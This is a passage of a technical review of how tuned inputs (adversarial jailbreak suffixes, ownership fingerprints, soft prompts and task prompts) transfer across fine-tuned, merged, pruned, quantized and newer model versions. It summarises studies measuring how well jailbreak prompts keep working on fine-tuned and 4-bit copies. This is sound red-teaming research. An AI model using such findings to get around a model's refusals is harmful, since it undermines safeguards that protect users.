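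Chang's models support the view that the content of safety training matters. When the researchers replaced the safety examples with others from different public sources and changed nothing else, the judged rate of non-refusal fell from 49% to 25%. Models from the same training run but with different safety training correlated at 0.558, compared with 0.814 for models from separate runs with the same safety training. So the finding that the training run matters most holds only when the safety training is the same.

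Nearly all of that disagreement came from one of the two prompt collections, whose developers had also supplied some of the original safety examples. The correlation was 0.390 on that collection and 0.821 on the other, the latter slightly higher than for separate runs with the same safety training. New safety data seems to mainly change how a model responds to the kinds of jailbreak that the old or new examples cover. A new version could therefore block one family of old prompts while another still works almost as well as before.

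A shared base model or family comes second. Among models with comparable safety training, it helps predict which inputs transfer, and it probably explains why Hofer's strings kept working on larger Qwen models. *AnchorRep* found that within a family, models with more similar representations shared more successful suffixes, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Across families the correlation was weakly negative, at −0.34, so similarity didn't help identify vulnerable targets. A shared family doesn't guarantee transfer when both models are hard to break, as with the two Llama 2 chat models.

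A difference in model size predicts transfer the least. Hofer's many-task strings dropped only from 36.0% to 29.6% when moved from Qwen3-32B to a model with seven times as many weights, and the single-task strings hardly changed. Suffixes tuned on the smaller Vicuna model nearly always worked on larger ones, but suffixes tuned on either size of Llama 2 failed on the other.

This ranking is tentative, because the studies varied different things and used different kinds of text. Chang and colleagues have released the weights of their safety-trained models, which would allow a cleaner test. Someone could tune suffixes on one model and try them on versions where only the safety data, the training run or the data recipe differs.

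## Fine-tuned, merged, pruned and quantized copies of the same model

Most developers adapt an existing model instead of training a new one. A tuned input usually keeps more of its effect after fine-tuning, merging, pruning or quantization than after a switch to another model family, but less than an hour of fine-tuning can still halve that effect.

Some of the most detailed measurements come from ownership fingerprints. A company that releases an open model may suspect that a competitor is selling a fine-tuned copy in violation of the licence. It can't inspect the competitor's weights, but it can send requests through the API. So it tunes a secret string that makes its own model give a set answer to a question, then tries the string on the competitor's model. The string has to work on every modified descendant of the company's model without transferring to other model families.

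### One set answer across many copies

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SRAF*, tuned fingerprints for Llama-2-7B and tested them on copies that other developers had made. They used the same search method as Zou's adversarial suffixes, with 64 adjustable tokens in the cells of a small table, where odd text looks less suspicious to a filter. They tuned some strings on Llama-2-7B alone and others by joint optimization over several related models and prompt formats:

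$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s} \; \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log P\big(y \mid p, s;\, M_i, t_j\big)$$

Here $s$ is the string, $p$ the question and $y$ the set answer. $M_1$ to $M_N$ are the related models, and $t_1$ to $t_K$ are the formats, meaning the markers and headings around the user's message. The best combination used two models and two formats. The second model was a version of Llama-2-7B pruned to 2.7 billion weights. Only one of the formats had chat markers.

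Two earlier fingerprints, TRAP and ProFLingo (both 2024), use strings that were each tuned on a single model. TRAP makes the model answer with a chosen number. It uses the same search as the new fingerprint, so Wang and colleagues treat their own single-model string as a stand-in for TRAP. They also applied the new joint optimization to ProFLingo. The table shows how often each string produced the chosen answer.

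| Model | SRAF, one model | SRAF, joint | ProFLingo, one model | ProFLingo, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (source) | 78% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| After reinforcement learning (PPO) | 80% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 34% | 82% | 28% | 82% |
| WizardMath (mathematics) | 30% | 58% | 42% | 76% |
| Vicuna (conversation) | 14% | 56% | 52% | 84% |
| Chinese version | 8% | 60% | 28% | 72% |
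| Finance version | 2% | 16% | 24% | 48% |
| Llemma (mathematics) | 2% | 4% | 14% | 28% |
| Code Llama (programming) | 0% | 12% | 20% | 44% |

All these scores are multiples of 2%, so each probably comes from 50 questions, and small differences mean little. Models unrelated to Llama 2 almost never gave the set answers, so the baseline should be close to zero, and the retained effect is roughly the copy's score divided by the original model's. On Vicuna, the single-model string retains 14/78, or 18%, of its effect, and the joint string retains 56/98, or 57%.

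The same method also helped on newer models. Single-model strings for Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Ministral-3-8B kept 30% to 45% of their effect on the instruction-tuned versions, and joint strings kept 77% to 85%.

ProFLingo, the older method, beat SRAF on most of the copies, with or without joint optimization. But its strings look like gibberish, so a competitor can filter them out more easily.

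### How much training, and what kind

The copies at the bottom of the table had by far the most further training. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 on about 500 billion more tokens, mostly code, which is a quarter of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. Llemma's developers then trained Code Llama on about 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Vicuna's developers used only about 125,000 conversations. Code Llama's further training was enough to change much of how the model processes text, so it is unsurprising that a string tuned on Llama 2 has no effect on it.

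The amount of training doesn't fully explain the results. WizardMath has a similarity near 1.0 to Llama-2-7B by one measure that compares weights directly, yet the single-model string fell from 78% to 30% on it. A search that stops once the source model gives the set answer may leave that answer only slightly more likely than the alternatives, so even a small shift in the weights can change the answer.

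The kind of training probably matters because some training works against the string. For example, a model that learns a new way to begin its answers has more alternatives to the set answer. The two methods of training from human preferences also gave very different results, 80% and 34%. Both methods normally keep a model close to its starting point, so the length and settings of the run may explain more of the difference than the choice of method.

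Changing the text around the string can lower its success rate as much as changing the weights. When Wang's team tested the single-model string with each of nine system prompts on an unmodified Llama-2-7B, its success rate fell from 78% to between 18% and 48%. A harmless instruction to act as a tax adviser caused one of the largest drops. The joint string's success rate stayed between 72% and 96%. If a fingerprint or any other tuned text fails on a deployed model, a tester therefore can't tell from the failure alone whether the weights are different or only the system prompt is.

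Surprisingly, tuning on several prompt formats also protected against changes in the weights. Varying the formats while tuning on one model raised success on Vicuna from 14% to 34%, slightly more than the 31% from adding a related model. Wang and colleagues suggest that a string tuned on varied formats has to work through the way the model processes the question's meaning, which copies inherit. A simpler explanation is that averaging over formats makes the set answer much more likely than the alternatives, so it can remain the most likely answer after larger changes to the weights. The joint string also worked over 90% of the time under highly random sampling, which fits this explanation.

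The choice of second model also affects how well a string transfers. Adding WizardMath gave an average success rate below 10% on the fine-tuned copies, little better than the 9% for Llama-2-7B alone. Adding the pruned model, whose weights differ far more from the original's, gave about 22%. A near-duplicate rules out few bad strings because almost any string that works on the original also works on it. Adding a specialised model helps mostly within its speciality. A string tuned jointly on the finance version worked 94% of the time on that version and 4% on Code Llama.

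Optimizing one string for two models worked only when the models were related. When the second model came from outside the Llama 2 family, the string worked only 2% of the time even on Llama-2-7B. Schaeffer's adversarial images, though, could work on eight models at once. A 64-token string may be too short to work on each model in a different way, or the search may have needed more than 1,000 steps.

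### Merged and pruned copies

In the simplest kind of merging, the developer takes the difference between each fine-tuned model and their common base, scales the differences, and adds them to the base:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

Wang's team merged Llama-2-7B with WizardMath in eight ways. After plain addition, the single-model string worked 58% of the time, between its scores on the two parents (78% and 30%). Four other methods, variants of DARE and DELLA, discard many of the weight differences and enlarge the rest. On those four merges, the string worked only 18% to 26% of the time, less often than on either parent, so the merging must have caused part of the drop. The joint string worked 94% of the time after plain addition and 52% to 62% of the time on those four merges.

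Pruning did more harm than the amount removed would suggest. The table gives the success rates after pruning 5% or 10% of the model.

| What the pruning removes | SRAF, one model | SRAF, joint |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at random | 44% | 78% |
| 5% rated least important | 14% | 72% |
| 10% at random | – | 38% |
| 10% rated least important | 4% | 14% |

The importance ratings come from gradients, which estimate how much the loss would rise without a given part. Removing the least important parts makes the string less effective than removing parts at random does, which seems odd. Perhaps the string works through parts of the network that ordinary text rarely uses, which the ratings would therefore mark as unimportant. That would fit with the adversarial images that Nakkiran built from classifiers' quirks, but it is a guess from one comparison.

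No string produced the set answer on models pruned by removing the parts with the smallest weights. This result is hard to interpret, because a pruned model that can no longer write sensible text would also score zero. Other compressed versions, such as one pruned with Wanda, gave the set answer only when they were included in the tuning.

### When a weak response is enough

A fingerprint can lose much more of its effect than a safety tool can and still be useful. A refusal image that worked on only 14% of requests would be too unreliable to deploy. Vicuna gave the set answer at that same rate, seven times out of 50, and this is strong evidence that it descends from the fingerprinted model, because the single-model string triggered unrelated models at most 2% of the time. At a 2% false-alarm rate, fewer than one in 10,000 such tests would produce seven or more set answers.

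Joint optimization weakens this advantage because it also raises the false alarm rate. The average on unrelated models rose from 0.3% to 3.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 8%. The 12% on Code Llama, which Wang and colleagues describe as a detectable signal, is about six answers out of 50. An unrelated model with Qwen's false alarm rate would produce six or more about one time in five. The owner of Llama 2 could therefore confidently accuse the makers of Vicuna, but not those of Code Llama.

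Llama-3.1-8B, from the same developer's next generation, gave the set answers at most 6% of the time, no more than an unrelated model might, while the reinforcement-learning copy behaved like the original. The paper says that Llama 3.1 shares Llama 2's tokenizer and concludes that the fingerprint can tell generations apart by their weights. But Llama 3.1 has a new tokenizer with about four times as many entries, so the string reaches it as different tokens, which may explain the low rate instead.

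### Jailbreaks inherited from the base

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, measured the effect of ordinary fine-tuning more systematically. They fine-tuned each of eight open chat models on five harmless datasets, two of general instructions, two of programming and one of school mathematics. The datasets had 8,000 to 80,000 examples, and each run made one pass through its data, which took about 45 minutes for the smaller models. The fine-tuned copies still refused nearly all plain harmful requests.

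They then tuned jailbreak prompts on each base model with Zou's method and tried them on its five copies. Prompts tuned on a copy's own base worked better than prompts tuned on other bases. A separate set of suffixes, tuned jointly on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna, gives a sense of the difference. They worked on 40.2% of requests to the fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, but on 0.6% for copies of Llama-2-13B and 2.8% for copies of Qwen2.5-7B. (Siblings that are not copies can share some weaknesses too, as the larger Qwen3 models did when Hofer and colleagues tested strings from a small one.)

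Many prompts stopped working on the fine-tuned copies even when they had been tuned on the right base model. The table compares these base-tuned prompts with new prompts tuned directly on the copies. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

| Base model | Old prompts on the base | Old prompts on its copies | New prompts on the copies | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45% | 24.4% | 47.4% | 54% |
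| Llama-2-13B | 24% | 9.4% | 29.6% | 39% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34% | 12.4% | 34.8% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43% | 17.2% | 43.8% | 40% |
| Qwen-7B | 48% | 17.8% | 48.4% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30.0% | 59.0% | 56% |
| Gemma-7B | 64% | 24.4% | 65.0% | 38% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 72% | 39.6% | 70.2% | 55% |

Between 36% and 56% of the prompts that worked on the base model also worked on the copies. The range was similar for two other sets of harmful requests, from 30% to 63%. Because few models complied without an attack, these shares are close to the share of the attack's effect that the copies retained. They are slightly low because Tan's team counted a prompt only if it worked on both the base and the copy, which excludes prompts that failed on the base but worked on the copy.

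New prompts worked about as well on the fine-tuned copies as the old ones had on the base model, so fine-tuning did not make the models harder to attack. The old prompts failed because they no longer fitted the changed weights. An operator who sees known jailbreaks lose half their effect after fine-tuning would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model has become safer.

The subject of the fine-tuning data made little difference. On the five copies of Llama-2-7B, old prompts worked between 21% and 27% of the time, whether the data covered mathematics, programming or general instructions. The large differences between copies in the fingerprint tests are therefore probably due more to how long and how hard developers trained each copy than to the subject. Adversarial images kept a similar share of their effect, 44% to 73%, when fine-tuning did not change the vision encoder.

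One further result is difficult to explain. Before fine-tuning as usual, Tan and colleagues reordered the units in some layers and rescaled numbers in others, without changing any of the model's answers. A stronger set of prompts, tuned on the public model, worked on 69.6% of requests to ordinary copies of Llama-2-7B but on only 18.2% of requests to copies altered this way.

Every prompt must therefore work equally well on the original and rearranged models before fine-tuning, so the difference must arise during it. Reordering alone shouldn't matter, since a reordered network learns the same things with its parts in a different order. Rescaling might, because it changes how far each training step moves the weights. But when Tan's team varied the learning rate and the length of fine-tuning, success stayed about the same. The two changes would be worth testing separately before anyone relies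 on this as a defence.

### Rounding to 8 and 4 bits

Developers usually store language-model weights in 16 bits each. Quantization to 8 bits leaves 256 possible values per weight, and quantization to 4 bits leaves 16. A common method takes a small group of weights, finds the smallest and largest, spaces the allowed values evenly between them, and rounds each weight to the nearest one:

$$\hat{w} = w_{\min} + \Delta \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w - w_{\min}}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^{b}-1}$$

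Here $b$ is the number of bits. If a group's weights run from −0.15 to 0.15, the allowed values at 4 bits are 0.02 apart, so a weight of 0.037 becomes 0.03. At 8 bits the allowed values are 17 times closer together, and the same weight becomes about 0.0371. A 4-bit copy has billions of these small errors.

Older studies of image classifiers suggested that such errors would break tuned inputs. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) found that adversarial images transferred poorly between full-precision and low-precision classifiers. One of its two proposed explanations is that rounding inside the network can erase or enlarge a small change. If the allowed activations are 0.1 apart, a change from 0.41 to 0.44 disappears because both round to 0.4, while a change from 0.44 to 0.47 grows to a full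 step of 0.1.

Their second reason is that the two networks' gradients point in different directions, so the pixel changes that most affect one network are not the ones that most affect the other. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, reported the same two effects in small classifiers for microcontrollers. Adversarial images from the full-precision network were less effective against 8-bit versions than against 16-bit versions, as expected, since 8-bit rounding is coarser.

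Large, visible changes to a picture survive rounding better. In *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024) made adversarial patches on a 32-bit classifier and tested them on versions with fewer bits. These patches are squares of noise that cover part of a picture and make a classifier mislabel it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the patches' success rate fell by only 2 to 4 points at 8 bits and by 7 to 10 at 4 bits.

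On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the losses were much bigger. Success against one classifier, Inception-v3, fell from 89.1% to 60.1% at 8 bits and to 55.3% at 4 bits. The patches still work, as Guesmi and colleagues emphasise, but a loss of a third at 8 bits is more than one would expect from rounding errors. For most of these classifiers, training continued with simulated rounding, so the weights changed by more than the rounding itself. This can't fully explain the loss, because a classifier that they only rounded after training lost about as much.

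In the same study, the cosine between the patch gradients of the 32-bit and 8-bit networks was 0.28, an angle of about 74 degrees, and it fell further with fewer bits. The gradients agreed even less for attacks that spread tiny changes over the whole picture. Yet the patches kept most of their effect on CIFAR-10. A finished artifact can still work on the new network without pointing in the best direction for it, so the gradients can differ a lot before the artifact fails.

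These results don't carry over directly to language models. Many of the older classifiers rounded their activations as well as their weights, so the rounding was applied directly to the values computed from the tuned pixels. Tools for language models often round only the weights. The older classifiers were also much smaller than language models, and some used as little as one bit per weight.

More recent measurements on language models show almost no loss from quantization. Tan and colleagues took the copies they had fine-tuned on general instructions and ran each at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Averaged over the eight models, their stronger set of jailbreak prompts worked on 75% of requests at 16 bits, 76% at 8 bits and 74% at 4 bits. No single model changed by more than 6 points, which is within the noise for 100 requests. Reinforcement learning on top of the fine-tuning lowered the average more,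 to 67%. The prompts came from a method that favours prompts likely to keep working after fine-tuning, so they may also work better after quantization than a plain suffix would.

### A model that changes before anyone attacks it

An artifact can keep its full effect on a quantized copy even when quantization changes how the model behaves without the artifact. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) first compared the open model Qwen3-4B with its quantized copies without any attack. The table shows the share of 300 requests in each test that Qwen complied with, as judged by another model.

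| Kind of request | 16 bits | 8 bits | AWQ | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Unsafe | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Clear, harmless instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Everyday requests from real users | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |

With plain 4-bit rounding, the model complied with deceptive requests 11 percentage points more often, although it followed clear instructions about as well as before. It also complied with unsafe requests 4.3 points more often, but that is a difference of 13 requests and could be chance. With AWQ, which usually also uses 4 bits but protects the weights that most influence the activations, the model complied with unsafe requests slightly less often than the original did. Knowing that a model was quantized to 4 bits is therefore not enough to predict what happens to its safeguards.

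Compliance rates for very small models need careful interpretation because quantization can make their answers incoherent. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 4-bit quantization raised measured compliance with unsafe requests from 56.7% to 77.6%. But 42% of the quantized model's answers were badly repetitive, up from 3%, so part of the rise probably came from gibberish that the judge did not label as a refusal.

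The researchers then looked for a single suffix that would make the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B comply while the original refused. They tuned it on both versions at once, using 24 requests, and tested it on 426 others. This experiment measures whether the two versions differ enough for one string to affect them differently. It does not test transfer, because the search used the target model as well as the source.

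| Version | Complied without the string | Complied with the string | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 35.9% | 32.6% | −3.3 |
| 4 bits | 44.1% | 46.2% | +2.1 |

With the string attached, the 4-bit copy complied 13.6 points more often than the original. That looks like a serious weakness until one separates its parts:

$$\underbrace{13.6}_{\text{gap with the string}} \approx \underbrace{8.2}_{\text{gap without it}} + \underbrace{2.1}_{\text{rise in the copy}} + \underbrace{3.3}_{\text{fall in the original}}$$

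Most of the compliance gap between the original and the copy existed before the string was added. The string widened the gap mainly by making the original more cautious. It raised the copy's compliance by 2.1 points, or about nine of 426 requests. Agnihotri and colleagues call the effect modest, and they ran the search on only one model family, without repeat runs or confidence intervals.

A simpler judge, which only looks for refusal phrases, gave a much more dramatic result. By that count, the string raised the 4-bit copy's compliance from 46.2% to 80.1% and the original's from 38.3% to 44.6%. In a sample of 64 requests, the string increased the number of the copy's answers that opened with "Sure" from 2 to 37. But the search rewarded only an agreeable opening, and many of those answers contained little that was harmful. The two versions respond differently to the same text, but mostly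 in their wording.

The same distinction matters for a safety tool. Suppose an image lowers the original model's compliance with harmful requests from 36% to 20%, and the operator then switches to a 4-bit copy that complies 44% of the time without the image and 28% with it. The image still removes 16 points, so its retained effect is 100%. Retuning it would be the wrong repair, since the model's own safeguards have weakened. The operator can discover this only by also testing the copy without the image, because comparing 28% with the original's 36% would suggest that the image had lost half its effect.

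## Task prompts carried over to a newer model

Developers tune many prompts to make a model better at ordinary tasks, such as sorting film reviews or finding objects in photographs, rather than to attack or safeguard it. They would like to keep these prompts when a newer model arrives. Readable prompts often keep some of their benefit on the newer model, but soft prompts usually lose most of theirs, even when someone translates them for that model first.

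### Translating a soft prompt through the vocabulary

A soft prompt's vectors take the place of word embeddings, and two models store the same word as different vectors. Lester and colleagues therefore tried to translate soft prompts between models using the words in both models' vocabularies, a method they called recycling. It requires only the two embedding tables, with no task examples or further training of the prompt.

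In the simplest version, they fit a matrix $Y$ that turns the old model's word embeddings into the new model's, and then apply the same matrix to the prompt:

$$Y^{*} = \arg\min_{Y} \sum_{w} \lVert Y s_w - t_w \rVert^{2}, \qquad p'_i = Y^{*} p_i$$

Here $s_w$ and $t_w$ are the embeddings of word $w$ in the old and new models, $p_i$ is one of the prompt's 100 vectors, and $p'_i$ is its translation. They fitted the matrix on 4,000 English tokens. A second version replaces the matrix with a small neural network. A third writes each prompt vector as a weighted sum of the old model's word embeddings, then applies the same weights to the new model's embeddings.

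All three versions assume that prompt vectors behave like word embeddings. This is doubtful, because training tends to push prompt vectors to large values, and a map fitted on ordinary words may be wrong for values that large.

The tests used T5 models of two sizes, Base and Large. Some of the Base models differed only in their random seed. The models labelled film reviews from two standard datasets, SST2 and IMDB, as positive or negative. The table gives the average accuracy.

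| New model | Reviews | No prompt | Random vectors | Recycled prompt | Prompt trained on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Base | SST2 | 59.2% | 56.3% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| T5 Base | IMDB | 65.6% | 62.8% | 67.1% | 94.2% |
| T5 Large | SST2 | 75.0% | 70.8% | 69.6% | 95.5% |
| T5 Large | IMDB | 77.2% | 81.0% | 80.3% | 96.1% |

On SST2, a newly trained prompt raised the Base models' accuracy by 33.1 points, while a recycled one raised it by 5.5, or 17% as much. On IMDB, the recycled prompt's gain was 5% of the new prompt's. On the Large model, recycled prompts gave worse SST2 results than no prompt.

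The abstract is more encouraging, reporting that 88.9% of prompts were successfully recycled in the best settings. A recycled prompt counts as successful if the new model does better with it than with no prompt, by any margin. That figure matches the results for prompts moved from Base to Large on IMDB, where 72 of 81 passed this test. But random vectors also beat the unprompted Large model on IMDB, by 3.8 points on average. Only 42 of the 81 recycled prompts did better than the random average, about as many as expected by chance.

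Recycling carried over some information in other settings. On SST2, 75.3% of prompts moved from the Large model to Base models beat the random average, as did 54.9% of those moved between Base models.

The scoring was also lenient, because the researchers compared only the probabilities of the two permitted answers, "positive" and "negative". When the model could generate any text, recycled prompts scored zero because it wrote something else, often just a full stop. Lester and colleagues then added a second prompt, trained on the new model only to make it write one of the two permitted words. The model now gave valid answers, but nearly always the same one. When it did give the other answer, it was right every time, so the recycled prompt still carried some information about the task but had mostly lost control over the model's output.

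Prompts also became harder to recycle the longer they were trained. Lester and colleagues trained source prompts for 20,000 steps, although the prompts were already within 2.25% of their best performance after 2,000. The extra training made the recycled versions less reliable, probably by fitting the prompts to the source model's quirks. Zou's adversarial suffixes also transferred less well after the later tuning steps.

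How the prompts were initialized also made a difference. On SST2, 50.0% of the prompts initialized from the embeddings of the answer words and other vocabulary beat the unprompted model after recycling, compared with 29.6% of those initialized with random numbers.

### Unchanged vectors in the next release

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes soft prompts that help a vision-language model find objects in specialised images, such as aerial photographs, X-rays and pictures of sorted waste. The researchers trained a separate prompt for each of 20 datasets on Qwen3-VL-8B, using ten labelled examples. Most prompts had only one to three vectors. The researchers then loaded the same vectors, unchanged, into Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model from the same family.

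They also tried transferring each prompt as text. They had Qwen3-VL-8B describe the objects in the training pictures while the soft prompt was active, then condensed its descriptions into a written instruction. The table gives the average score over the 20 datasets, from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean more accurately placed and labeled boxes.

| What the model received | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
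|---|---|---|
| Names of the objects only | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Names and soft prompt | 14.7 | 10.7 |
| Names and written description | 12.5 | 9.3 |

The soft prompts added 3.9 points on the old model and 0.8 on the new one:

$$R = \frac{10.7-9.9}{14.7-10.8} \approx 21\%$$

Scores rose on 13 of the 20 datasets, by an average of 2.9 points, and fell on the other seven, by an average of 3.1. The mean gain across all 20 was 0.8 points, which could easily be chance given how much the results varied.

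A second table in the paper lists the transferred prompts' average as 11.6 instead of 10.7, which would double the gain and put the retained effect at 44%. The lower average includes a score of 1.3 for industrial images, which is exactly what the second table's individual results would give if the waste-sorting dataset had scored 0 instead of the listed 9.8. A single failed run may therefore explain more than half of the difference, as well as the paper's finding that transfer hurts performance on industrial images.

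In the second table, the vectors beat the written descriptions on 18 of the 20 datasets, and both scored below 4 on the other two. This is surprising, since text is supposed to transfer easily between models. The descriptions had helped the old model, but on average the new model scored slightly lower with them than with the object names alone. Most of their benefit on the old model had little to do with the soft prompt, since descriptions written without it averaged 12.2 there, only 0.3 less than those written with it.

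Training new prompts does not always restore the benefit. The researchers repeated the whole procedure on Gemma-4-12B, from a different developer, and tested the result on eight datasets. The new prompts added 0.8 points on average, compared with 4.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B on the same datasets. Yet on examples held back from training, the chosen settings had scored 11 points higher than no prompt. A team that retunes for a new model needs a proper test set, because a handful of held-back examples can be badly misleading.

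### Kinship, task or tuning

A retained effect of 21% to 44% is low, but the soft-prompt attacks in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* transferred even less well, nearly always failing on independently developed models. The two experiments differ in at least three ways that could affect this comparison.

One possible explanation is how closely the models are related. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B come from the same developer, while the failed attacks were transferred between models such as Llama and Mistral, which have different developers. The attack study supports this explanation, because its soft prompts kept working on fine-tuned copies of the model they were trained on.

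The tasks also differ. A detection prompt accompanies a query that already names the objects, so a model that gets little out of the vectors can still detect them, and a slight improvement shows up in the score. An attack has to overturn a refusal, and a slight push in that direction usually counts as a failure. The T5 results show how much the task can matter. The same recycled prompts scored 64.7% when the model chose between two answers and zero when it had to write one.

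The tuning also differed, with the attacks using 80 vectors and the detection prompts mostly using one to three, each starting as the embedding of a space. The detection prompts' vectors seem to have stayed fairly close to the embeddings of real words. When the researchers replaced each trained vector with the nearest word embedding, the prompts still beat the baseline on six of eight datasets and kept about a third of their gain on those six. A related model may well process such vectors in a similar way.

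A short prompt can still be highly specific to one model. In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) trained single vectors that act as new words for visual concepts, such as a particular dog. They used three models that take text as input: Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images; OWL-v2, which finds described objects; and a version of CLIP that classifies pictures. They moved the vectors between models with a linear map much like the one for T5, fitted on more than 40,000 shared words.

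The map translated the embeddings of ordinary words left out of the fitting, and these worked nearly as well as the receiving model's own embeddings. But the trained vectors lost much of their effect when translated. An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* (2024), gives the best result for each direction as a share of what a vector trained on the receiving model achieves.

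| Vector trained for | Used for generating | Used for detecting | Used for classifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | – | up to 28% | up to 59% |
| Detecting | up to 30% | – | up to 26% |
| Classifying | up to 84% | up to 28% | – |

These figures are generous because each comes from the most favourable of four datasets, and the calculation does not subtract the model's performance without the trained vector.

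The reason for the loss became clearer when Trabucco and colleagues forced each vector to stay close to an unrelated word. A vector could lie nearer to "cat" than to any other word and still make Stable Diffusion draw a vase. Such vectors worked about as well as ones that started from a fitting word. The researchers compare this to an adversarial attack.

The algebra of a linear map shows what happens to such a vector. Write it as the embedding of a nearby word plus a small trained offset $\varepsilon$, and apply the map $T$:

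$$T(s_w + \varepsilon) = T s_w + T\varepsilon \approx t_w + T\varepsilon$$

The new model receives its own embedding of the nearby word, plus an offset tuned for a different network. If the word is "cat" and the offset produced the vase with the original model, the new model will probably treat the input as just "cat".

The offset also takes effect late in the network. Trabucco and colleagues trained a vector for "sombrero" close to the vector for "strawberry", then cut the text encoder off after different numbers of layers. Stable Diffusion drew strawberries when only the early layers were used, and the sombrero appeared only when the last layers were included. The vector seems to depend on how those last layers respond to a small offset, and another model's layers need not respond the same way.

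More general content travelled better. Vectors trained for classifying let Stable Diffusion draw common things correctly but lost the details of individual subjects.

Kinship between the models is probably the most important of the three factors. It is the only one that the attack study varied while keeping the task and the tuning method the same, and varying it changed the result from near-total failure to consistent success. Heavy tuning seems to make transfer worse. An easy, direct test would be to load the Qwen detection prompts into an unrelated vision-language model that takes vectors of the same width.

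### Readable prompts on unfamiliar models

Any model can interpret a readable prompt without translation, but the advice in it may not help.

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested six automatic methods of improving prompts on eight models from several developers. The methods started from one sentence asking for the best move in a chess puzzle and could add instructions, worked examples or both. For each of seven models, the researchers then tested the highest-scoring prompt, unchanged, on the other seven models, for a total of 49 combinations.

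Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 cases, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. Many of the changes were small, and the smallest reported gain, 0.18 percentage points, equals one puzzle out of 559.

A prompt's gain on the model it was tuned on was a poor guide to its effect on other models. The most successful search raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's average accuracy from 26.3% to 33.9%, but its prompt lowered accuracy on five of the other seven models. The best prompt for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, improved all seven others. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than any search run directly on DeepSeek achieved on average. That gain was also larger than the prompt's gain on Jev, so the retained effect was above 100%.

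The way Jev works may explain this. It picks a move from a list of legal ones instead of writing text, so it cannot make an illegal move or misformat its answer. A search on Jev can therefore reward only better moves. Flash Lite gave an illegal or unreadable answer about 5% of the time, so some of its improvement could have come from reducing these errors, which most of the other models made less often.

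The prompts also differed in content. About 78% of the text in Flash Lite's best prompts was examples, and the rest was chess advice. Examples can reduce accuracy even on the model they were selected for. A method that only adds examples lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 31.7% to 23.2%.

Several of the searches used GEPA, a method that rewrites prompts using written feedback and keeps the candidates that do best on different examples. According to Lesort and colleagues, GEPA's developers found that prompts tuned on a small model could beat prompts that other methods had tuned directly on a larger one. The chess study found this pattern in only a few cases. A team that tunes prompts on a small model to save money should therefore test them on the large one before relying on them.

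### Instructions and layout

The chess prompts mixed several ingredients, so it is hard to tell which of them transferred. In *APO-DD*, Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026) separated two ingredients, the written instructions and the layout of the chat messages, in prompts for untangling a busy group chat into its separate conversations. They tuned each one alone and both together, using a method based on GEPA. They did this for four versions of the task, which differ in whether the model links a message to an earlier message or to a whole conversation, and in whether it can also see later messages.

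On Qwen3.5-9B, the model used for tuning, optimizing the layout improved results in all four versions of the task, while optimizing the instructions did not help consistently. The best layout averaged 68.7 out of 100 across seven measures, compared with 57.5 for the best handwritten prompt.

The order reversed when the researchers gave the same prompts to Gemma-4-12B. The tuned instructions now beat the starting prompt in three of the four versions. In the fourth, the search had found nothing better than the starting instructions, so there was nothing to transfer. Most of the tuned layouts did worse than the starting layout.

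With Qwen, the best layout also ranked first on two other collections of chats, one about different topics and one from a different platform. Problems appeared only when the model changed, so overfitting to the tuning chats is unlikely to explain them.

The texts make this plausible. One set of instructions told the model to check whether two people had already been talking to each other, and not to rely only on shared keywords or close timing. That is good advice for anyone reading a group chat. The matching layout added lists of participants and marked which messages the model could not choose as an answer. Whether these additions help depends on what a particular model tends to overlook.

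The evidence is still limited. Takada and colleagues ran each search once and tried only one other model. Some of the tuned layouts also contained short instructions, so the study did not fully separate layout from instructions.

### An application that outlived its models

Prompts in deployed software have to work with whatever model comes next, and the software usually depends on many prompts at once. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, describe this for their company's product, Tursio, which turns questions in ordinary language into database operations and makes 33 language model calls for an average question. The developers built it on GPT-4-32k and then had to move it twice within about a year, because OpenAI withdrew both that model and the first replacement, GPT-4.5-preview.

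The original prompts had been refined until GPT-4-32k passed every test in the paper's collection. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview 97.3%. The paper doesn't give a score without the prompts, so it is unknown how much of their effect carried over, but the losses are much smaller than those of soft prompts or adversarial images.

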